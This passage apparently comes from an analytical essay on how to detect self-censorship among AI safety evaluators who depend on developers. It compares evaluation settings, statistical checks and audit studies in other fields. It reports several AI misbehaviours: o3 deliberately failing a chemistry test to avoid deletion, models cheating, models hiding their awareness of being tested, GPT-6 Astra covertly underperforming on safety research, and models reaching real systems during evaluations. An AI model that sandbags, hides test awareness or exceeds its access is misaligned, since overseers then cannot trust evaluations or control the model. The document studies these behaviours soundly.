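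They usually have better access to the model's reasoning. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. An evaluator who can't read the reasoning may miss some of the cheating and count it as success, so poorer access can make a model look either more or less capable.

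The reasoning also helps an evaluator tell a refusal from a failure, which affects the score. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, an evaluator that counts refusals as failures will report 30 per cent. One that excludes refusals will report 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent. Either score is correct if the evaluator states how it treated refusals.

### When the model recognises the test

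Sometimes the model itself behaves differently for different evaluators. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

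This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the second question by editing o3's reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which gives these figures, argues that evaluators need deeper access to do such work. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since it would receive the access, but an outsider certainly couldn't have run the experiment through the public product.

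*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), however, cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks changed the models' answers little or not at all. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the model and the test.

A model that recognises a test can also score below its ability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers, then submitted a failing score. An evaluator that saw only the answers could have honestly reported that o3 was poor at chemistry. Models don't always write down that they suspect a test. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

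Withholding an assessment can be the right scientific response, which makes self-censorship harder to identify. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. A reader who knew only that the assessment was missing might have blamed the evaluator's dependence on the developer.

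### Why better access can mask withheld findings

The evaluators with the most to lose often have the best access, so they start with more findings. Comparing how much insiders and outsiders publish therefore doesn't reliably show who is holding back.

Suppose a model has ten serious problems. An independent evaluator using the public version finds four and publishes them all. A dependent evaluator with an unfiltered version and the raw reasoning finds eight, but withholds two for fear of the developer and publishes six. Better access added four findings and self-censorship removed two, but the published counts show only a net gain of two, which makes dependence seem to have helped.

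Access had this kind of effect in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Despite the redactions, METR published conclusions drawn from internal data that outsiders couldn't see, which makes the assessment valuable. We can't tell from it whether METR also held something back, and a critic would learn almost nothing about that by finding METR more forthcoming than an outside group.

Weaker testing can also be mistaken for holding back. If a developer gives a dependent evaluator three days and an early version of the model, the evaluator may report less than outsiders do later, without having softened anything.

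### How much of a gap the settings explain

The obvious remedy is to rerun the tests with the same settings. In an invented example, a dependent evaluator reports that a model solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks, and an independent one reports 50 per cent. The independent evaluator then repeats its test with the other's version, software, token limit and scoring rule, and gets 35 per cent. Of the 20-point gap,

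50 − 35 = 15 points come from the settings, and
35 − 30 = 5 points remain.

Those five points could have causes other than self-censorship. If each evaluator ran 100 tasks once and their results were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining difference would run from about −8 to 18 points, so chance alone could explain it. One team may also be better at fixing small technical failures, or the teams may have used different settings that nobody wrote down.

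The split also depends on which evaluator does the rerun. If the dependent evaluator adopted the independent one's settings and got 42 per cent, the settings would explain 12 points of the gap and leave eight unexplained. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the better settings raised one team's result more than the other's. A fair report would give both.

### When the choice of settings is the self-censorship

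Matching the settings assumes that the evaluator's fear of the developer did not influence them. Yet an evaluator that wanted to avoid an alarming result could set a low token limit, use basic software or stop after one attempt. It would then have no alarming finding to delete, and every number in its report would be true.

Suppose that, of the 15 points, six arose because the developer supplied an older version and nine because the dependent evaluator chose a small token budget. If it chose that budget out of fear, those nine points are self-censorship, but the rerun with matched settings removes them and leaves a gap of only five points. Statisticians would call the budget a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Holding a mediator constant removes whatever part of the effect passes through it. Self-censorship could account for anything from none of the original gap to 14 points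 of it, depending on the reasons for the small budget and for the remaining five points, even before allowing for luck.

The six points from the older version don't count as holding back, because the developer chose which version to supply. Holding back should be measured against what the same evaluator would do with the same access but nothing to fear. The six points would count only if the evaluator could have had the newer version and preferred not to ask for it.

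An evaluator can have a good reason to use a weak setting. AISI uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running trend to compare new models with old ones, and because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It states that the limit understates what models can do, and it also publishes results with much higher limits. An evaluator using a low limit to protect a developer would have little reason to do either.

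A researcher can check whether an evaluator's choices favour particular developers. A limit that an evaluator sets before testing and applies to every developer's model is hard to explain as a favour to one of them. Smaller budgets for models from companies the evaluator needed would be more suspicious. METR did the opposite with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, giving it 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used until then. This is only mild evidence in METR's favour, because its software was using more tokens per step with this model, and tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

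### How to make the comparison fair

The table lists what a researcher needs to know about each report and who usually controls each item. The last column matters because the evaluator's choice of settings may be part of the self-censorship the researcher is trying to detect.

| Setting | What to record | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, date of access, known bugs | Developer |
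| Safety filters | On, off or partly off | Developer, sometimes at the evaluator's request |
| Tools and prompts | Software, instructions, tasks used for tuning | Evaluator |
| Computing budget | Tokens per attempt, number of attempts, feedback on answers | Evaluator, within its means |
| Time | Days between working access and first draft | Developer before release, evaluator afterwards |
| Written reasoning | Raw, summarised or none | Developer |
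| Scoring | Rules for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks | Evaluator |

With that information, the comparison could go as follows.

1. Both evaluators test the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same filters and the same access to its reasoning. If only one has privileged access, it reruns its tests without it, since the other can't do the reverse.
2. Each evaluator repeats its test with the other's software, budget and scoring rule, changing one setting at a time where money allows. They run every task several times and report results across a range of budgets. This takes some care, because evaluators don't even count budgets in the same units. In a joint study, AISI counted tokens while the security company Irregular counted turns.
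3. Both also test a reference model from a developer that neither of them needs. If the dependent evaluator scores that model four points lower as well, then four of the five leftover points are probably a habit of its testing and not a favour to anyone. As o3 and Sonnet showed, software can affect two models differently, so this correction is rough.
4. The evaluators publish the results with and without matched settings, the reason for each setting they chose, the date they chose it, and any runs they discarded. They also list the access they asked for and didn't get.

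If a gap remains after all this, the researcher should report it as unexplained. Emails or notes about why the evaluator chose a low budget could provide evidence that self-censorship caused part of the gap. More test runs couldn't, because a model performs the same under a low limit whatever the reason for the limit. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out self-censorship either, because the reruns cover only the tests that both evaluators agreed to run, and a frightened evaluator might have left out the most damaging one.

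## Find something to check the reports against

Two evaluators can use identical settings and still disagree about a model, and their scores won't show who is right. To find out, a researcher needs ground truth, which is an independent fact to check the reports against. Researchers who suspected pollution auditors of leniency could measure the same factory's emissions again. There is usually no comparable measurement for checking an evaluator's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.

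### Why a quiet year proves so little

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. No catastrophe had happened, but that was the likely outcome whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in thirty.

Suppose an evaluator puts a model's risk of causing a disaster at 1 per cent and a critic thinks the true figure is 3 per cent. The chance of no disaster is then 99 per cent if the evaluator is right and 97 per cent if the critic is. A reader who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should still give the critic a 49.5 per cent chance after the model causes no disaster. Ten such models in a row without a disaster would lower that only to 45 per cent. A disaster would be stronger evidence, but it would still leave a one-in-four chance that the evaluator had been right.

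A correct warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August 2026 after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could therefore help with fewer attacks even though it is better at hacking, and someone who only counted attacks might conclude that the warning had been exaggerated.

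Thresholds are harder to check than they sound because people have to judge whether a model has crossed one. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two honest experts could watch the same tests and disagree about how many is "many". Similarly, METR wrote in November that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, and hardly any later event could show that it should have written "likely".

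Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

### Six catastrophes and 236 models

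One model can't settle the matter, so a researcher might try to pool many. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for a manager who wants to know whether a production line has started turning out more faulty goods. If models take the place of the goods and catastrophes the place of the faults, the formula gives the number of models needed to tell a true risk of 3 per cent from a stated 1 per cent:

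*N* = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01))² ≈ 236.

The 0.842 again stands for 80 per cent power. The 1.645 allows a 5 per cent chance of accusing an evaluator whose 1 per cent figure was correct. It is smaller than the earlier 1.96 because the critic is looking only for understated risk.

Among 236 models, the researcher would expect 2.4 catastrophes if the risk was 1 per cent and 7.1 if it was 3 per cent. They could reject the evaluator's figure only if they saw at least six. Even 236 is too low, because the formula is an approximation that works badly for such small counts. An exact calculation gives 236 models about a 71 per cent chance of exposing the understatement, rather than 80 per cent, and the correction that NIST describes raises the requirement to 286 models.

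The table repeats the calculation for other risks.

| Stated risk | True risk | Models needed | Catastrophes expected if the true risk is as shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | About 2,400 | 7 |
| 1% | 3% | About 236 | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | About 22 | 2 |
| 10% | 30% | About 20 | 6 |

All of this assumes the evaluator wrote a percentage. METR wrote "low", which could describe most of the stated risks in the table and some of the true ones.

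A more practical check, based on the last row, is for evaluators to forecast less serious events that happen fairly often, such as outsiders getting round a model's safeguards within a month of its release. About 20 such forecasts would be enough to expose an evaluator that said 10 per cent when the true figure was 30. A bad record would be hard to explain away, though a good one would not prove that the evaluator was equally frank about catastrophes, where it might have more to fear from the developer.

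### Models do not come off a production line

The manager's formula works because every item comes off the same line with the same chance of a fault. Frontier models differ too much for the formula to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while its successor succeeded in every completed run. A researcher who pooled their results would be averaging quite different dangers.

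An average can hide a serious mistake. Suppose 200 of the 236 models are older ones with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, and the 36 newest have a risk of 19 per cent each. The average is still about 3 per cent. An evaluator that wrote "1 per cent" every time would have overstated the risk of the 200 old models and greatly understated the risk of the 36 new ones, which people would most want it to get right.

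The models' outcomes are also not independent. Successive models from one company may share a flaw, and an attacker's new technique can work on several models at once. After the first catastrophe, governments would change the rules and developers would change their safeguards, so later models would not face the same conditions as earlier ones.

### Testing the same model again

Researchers can't check the reports against the disasters themselves, so they need a substitute. The most direct one is a later test of exactly the same model. AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and later in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But the later test used a newer version of the model. Even if the two versions were equally able,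 the newer one would lead by at least that much about 18 per cent of the time by chance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the first result was too low.

If an evaluator wrote that a model could not do something and another team later got the same version to do it, the first report was wrong, although the reason might be weak testing rather than fear of the developer. A later failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded under other conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

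AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, is about the closest thing this field has to a known answer for checking evaluators' reports. The institute built Zero Energy, an imitation of a well-defended company network, and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. Those 11 successes give 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in this setting more than 76 per cent of the time. An evaluator that had reported GPT-6 Astra as incapable of such an attack would need to explain the discrepancy.

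It would have a partial defence, though, because a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 explains that they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result therefore can't contradict a report that GPT-6 Astra would struggle to get in from outside. It also doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection, since nobody was defending the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

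AISI's publishing the result is weaker evidence of its independence than it might seem. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the new model before release and without its safeguards, but the result confirmed OpenAI's own judgement, since OpenAI had already rated both models Critical. A finding of strong hacking ability isn't wholly bad for OpenAI's business either, because its Daybreak programme gives such models to people who defend networks. A case in which AISI contradicted a developer's claim of a lower rating would be stronger evidence.

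Several teams can check this kind of claim. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of 226 hacking challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also worked with OpenAI, so it was no more independent of the developer than AISI was. But it used different tasks and ranked the two models in the same order as AISI did, which would be quite a coincidence if either result were badly wrong.

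Researchers can check cyber ability far more directly than the risk of losing control of AI. They can see whether an attack compromised a network, then reset the network and run the attack again. GPT-6 Astra's typical success cost $429, by Constantin's account. Researchers can't run repeated trials of an AI trying to take over the world and count the successes. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the tests that companies report. A critic looking for a checkable error in an evaluator's work should therefore start with hacking, though an evaluator who reports frankly on hacking could still hold back about loss of control.

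### Waiting for real incidents

No evaluator designs real-world incidents, which makes them a useful check, but they arrive late. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. A mild report from the summer might therefore have seemed accurate in September and too mild by November.

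The agency's explanation also makes it hard to blame any tested model. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. If attackers are mostly using open models to exploit old flaws, the rise is weak evidence about whether METR or AISI described GPT-6 Astra correctly.

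Incidents inside the companies are easier to trace, because the developers know which model was running and have the logs. Martin also reported that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Such an incident would refute an evaluator's claim that a model stays within its limits. It would be only weak evidence against the claim that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because a model can exceed its limits without coming close to causing one.

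### What a trial with 153 beginners could settle

A controlled trial can show how much a model adds to what people could do anyway, which neither a retest nor an incident count can show. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

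Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, or 5.2 per cent, against five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so the result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the work proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have taken roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

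Other results from the trial were less reassuring. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Studies that measure different outcomes can give very different answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of biology problems that people solve at a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Two evaluators who are hiding nothing could therefore each cite a trial, one to say that AI gives beginners substantial help with biology and the other to say that nobody has shown it helps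 them in the laboratory.

So the laboratory trial's results are consistent both with an evaluator's claim in 2025 that these models gave beginners little practical help and with the view that they might double a beginner's chances. Both views concern models that developers had superseded before the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools could help more.

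Even the trial used to check the reports comes from people with some ties to the AI industry. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One of the two senior authors works at METR. The researchers registered their plan in advance and the funders had no authority over the design, so it is hard to see how anyone could have skewed the main result.

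### When the developer admits something later

A developer knows more about its model than any evaluator and has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about it, so its later admissions are useful for checking evaluators' reports. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model had covertly underperformed on some safety research. An evaluator that had endorsed the earlier description without reservation would now look too generous.

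But both statements may be true, since a model can respect its limits more reliably and still do worse work on certain subjects. The evaluator may also have been unable to discover the problem. To use the admission as evidence of self-censorship, a critic would need to know that the evaluator saw signs of the underperformance and left them out of its report.

Developers also choose which problems to admit and when. If a company has confirmed three problems that an evaluator missed, outsiders can't know whether there were more. A year without an admission is no better evidence that evaluators caught everything than a year without a disaster.

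### Publish the evidence and let others judge

Cotra would rather change what evaluators publish than wait for events to prove them right or wrong. In September 2026 she argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

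Readers could then tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra also expects publication to help rival companies, which learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. It would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from moving fast.

Brundage and colleagues had already raised the main objection in January. They argue that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The evidence that would best settle an argument would often also help a competitor, a hacker or someone making a weapon. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra accepts part of the objection.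 Even METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which she offers as a good example, included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code.

Publishing only part of the evidence can also mislead readers. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, five alarming and five reassuring, and the developer redacts four of the alarming ones as trade secrets. Readers see five reassuring pieces and one alarming one. An evaluator that honestly reports that the evidence is evenly balanced will look alarmist to them, while a timid one that calls the risk low will look sensible.

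Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see such material under secure conditions and send unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That could work for secrets that readers will never see, if the body doesn't also depend on the developers' goodwill. Cotra's approach takes less effort and works immediately for anything harmless enough to publish. An evaluator can publish the number of runs, the cost and a setup error, as AISI did, which is enough for readers to judge how far a result applies.

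### Check whether the conclusion follows

Even without ground truth, readers can check whether a report's conclusion follows from the evidence it presents. METR did this in May, when it faulted Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 without rejecting the conclusion, and outsiders can check METR's own reports the same way.

An evaluator that cites the laboratory trial for "no significant difference in completing the core tasks" is reporting it correctly, but one that cites it as showing that AI doesn't help beginners with biology has gone beyond the evidence in the developers' favor. A reader can see this without knowing how much AI really helps. The same is true when an evaluator changes "GPT-5.6 Sol did not get in" to "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot get in".

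A single overstatement may be carelessness, so it is more informative to check whether many overstatements tend to favour the developer. Specialists could read an evaluator's reports with the company names removed and mark every conclusion that goes further than its evidence. If they found ten and nine favoured the developer, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation, because errors equally likely to go either way would lean that far towards the developer only about 1 per cent of the time. This would be strong evidence of bias, but the bias could come from sincere agreement with the developer's staff as easily as from fear.

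This check can't detect evidence that the evaluator left out. If an evaluator drops its most alarming result and draws a mild conclusion from the rest, that conclusion will still follow from the evidence in the report.

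## Learn from fields where biased reporting was measured

Pollution auditors, share analysts and scholars of China all depend on the people they report on, and researchers have tried to measure how this affects their work. Others have measured how selectively medical journals present drug trials. Some attempts worked much better than others, mostly because of what the researchers could compare the reports with.

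### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Auditing a textile plant properly would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules. For these plants, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year,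 auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules as well. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those plants were above the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' figures lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' figures. Apparently auditors had been making up numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

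Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules cut this false reporting by 23.4 points, or about 80 per cent.

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new rules changed auditors' behaviour or only attracted more honest auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. Within the same firm, reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. So the same firms wrote different reports depending on who had hired them and who might check.

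Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over it. A few extremely dirty plants also affect the average, and capping the highest readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

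Random assignment showed that the new rules caused the change, and repeat measurements showed that the new reports were closer to the truth. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package and can't say how much each part contributed. An auditor who hoped to be rehired would report a false pass, but so would one whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work. The experiment changed both incentives, so it can't show how much of the false reporting came from fear of not being rehired.

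The second-year bonus probably helped, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so some other change that season could have caused the jump. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had recently rechecked their work, so the rechecks may have changed the comparison group they were meant to measure.

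### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

A reader of medical journals can't count the trials that never appeared in them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) identified unpublished antidepressant trials using files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and specify in advance how they will analyse it. They later submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the results.

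The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues searched for a journal article on each trial, and if they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed. "Questionable" in the table means that the trial missed its main target but did well on several lesser ones, or that it did not work as a test.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Unpublished |
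|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94 per cent), but the FDA had judged 38 out of 74 positive (51 per cent).

The journals also made the drugs look more effective. A drug's effect size here is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The inflation ranged from 11 per cent for one drug to 69 per cent for another.

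We can help separate omission from favourable presentation by taking only the trials that reached a journal but using the FDA's numbers for them, which gives an effect size of 0.37. Leaving out the other trials therefore accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and how the articles presented the published ones accounts for roughly the rise from 0.37 to 0.41. Someone who had compared each article with its own trial data, without a list of the missing trials, would have found less than half of the total rise.

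None of the 11 recast trials had found a statistically significant result on the main measure chosen in advance. The articles highlighted a different, favourable result. Two reported the main result less prominently and nine omitted it. Without the original plans, Turner and colleagues couldn't have known which result each company had promised to treat as the main one.

Even with the FDA's detailed files, Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies and authors never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them. The files also left out any trial that a company never meant to show the FDA, and the study covered only drugs that won approval. Drug companies also have their own products to sell, so the distortion is not evidence about what happens when an outsider depends on a company's goodwill.

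### Share analysts before and after Regulation Fair Disclosure

Share analysts' position is more like an AI evaluator's. They forecast companies' profits and recommend buying or selling the shares, and for years they relied on managers for private information. On 23 October 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought in Regulation Fair Disclosure, which requires companies to give important information to everyone at the same time. If analysts had been flattering managers to get information, they should have had less reason to do so afterwards.

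Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers punished critical analysts by reducing their access. They reasoned that an analyst who loses access will make worse forecasts, so they compared the accuracy of analysts' forecasts before and after a change in recommendation, using roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002. Analysts who had upgraded a share improved more, relative to their competitors, than analysts who had downgraded one. According to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), the evidence of favouritism was strongest before the regulation, and the researchers found no statistical evidence of it afterwards.

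This is good evidence that analysts had something to fear. It doesn't show whether the fear changed what they wrote, because the analysts who lost access after a downgrade had still published it.

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, measured the error in analysts' earnings forecasts by subtracting each company's actual earnings per share from the average forecast and dividing by the share price. They also looked at a second reform, the Global Settlement of December 2002, in which ten large banks agreed to pay $1.435 billion for failing to deal with their analysts' conflicts of interest, which came largely from the banks' wish to win business from the companies the analysts covered.

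| Period | Average overestimate, as a share of the share price | The same on a $50 share | Observations where the company made a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation Fair Disclosure | 1.72% | 86 cents | 16% |
| Between the regulation and the Settlement | 1.97% | 99 cents | 26% |
| After the Settlement | 0.41% | 21 cents | 14% |

These raw figures show no reduction in bias after the regulation. But the US economy went into recession in 2001, and far more companies made losses. An honest analyst who failed to foresee the recession would also have forecast too much profit that year. After allowing for economic conditions over a longer period, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri conclude that the regulation weakened analysts' motive to inflate their forecasts, and that the Settlement had an even bigger effect.

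Earlier researchers had less data. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri cite a study by Mohanram and Sunder of forecasts from October 1999 to December 2001. It found that analysts had become more optimistic after the regulation, which Mohanram and Sunder blamed on the recession. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* used data from only three quarters after the change. Over such a short period, it is very hard to separate the effect of a new rule from the effect of a bad year.

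The studies also measure different things. Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure* reports that forecasts didn't become less accurate when analysts lost their private contacts, but accuracy is different from bias. An analyst who is always 2 cents too high is more accurate, but still biased, compared with one who alternates between 4 cents too high and 4 cents too low and so has no bias on average. A rule that took away information and also removed the reason to flatter could therefore make forecasts more honest while leaving their accuracy unchanged.

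The regulation also didn't end analysts' dependence on managers. *Regulation FD*, a review of the research by Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), describes evidence suggesting that managers still privately gave selected analysts minor details, which the analysts combined with what they already knew. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) found in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* that brokers who hosted conferences for a company's managers later issued more accurate and timely forecasts about the company than other brokers did.

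Enforcement also varied. The SEC lost its first court case under the regulation in 2005. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports then became more informative, especially around private meetings that outsiders could observe. This suggests managers were again telling some analysts more than they told the public, though the effect later faded. A researcher who labels everything before October 2000 "dependent" and everything after "independent" is therefore comparing a period of more dependence with one of somewhat less.

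Unlike the others, these researchers could eventually check every forecast against actual profits, and they had hundreds of thousands of forecasts. But they had no similar group of American companies that the regulation didn't affect. The recession, the Settlement and other new rules on analysts' pay all arrived within about two years, and no number of forecasts could fully separate their effects.

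### What China scholars said about themselves

Researchers can also ask people whether they censor themselves. In 2018, Greitens and Truex surveyed social scientists who study China from universities and think tanks outside the mainland. These scholars often need visas, archives and interviews that the Chinese authorities can refuse. Greitens and Truex invited 1,967 people, and 562 (29 per cent) completed the survey.

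Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, call repression "a rare but real phenomenon". Over the previous ten years, about 9 per cent of respondents had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for an interview with the authorities. About 5 per cent reported trouble getting a visa, and 2 per cent believed China had banned them. Twenty-six per cent of those who used archives had been denied access.

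Many more scholars had changed their own behaviour.

| What scholars said they had done at some time in their careers | Share |
|---|---|
| Described a project differently while in China | 48.9% |
| Moved a project's focus to something less sensitive | 23.7% |
| Dropped a project because it was sensitive | 15.5% |
| Published anonymously | 1.6% |

None of these figures measures how often scholars self-censor. A scholar can describe a project tactfully to an official without changing the published article. Scholars who dropped a project may have been protecting their access, but many respondents said they were protecting Chinese colleagues and interviewees, who could suffer far more than a foreign professor. One respondent decided against fieldwork in Xinjiang partly because it could endanger informants, and asked whether that counted as self-censorship.

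About 70 per cent of the China scholars surveyed agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field, while 7 per cent disagreed. (The paper gives 68 per cent in its introduction and 70 in its results.) The question was about the field, and a significant number of respondents wrote that they didn't censor themselves, but newspapers could easily report the result as "70 per cent of China scholars censor themselves". Respondents could all agree that there was a problem even if they all knew of the same three colleagues who did it.

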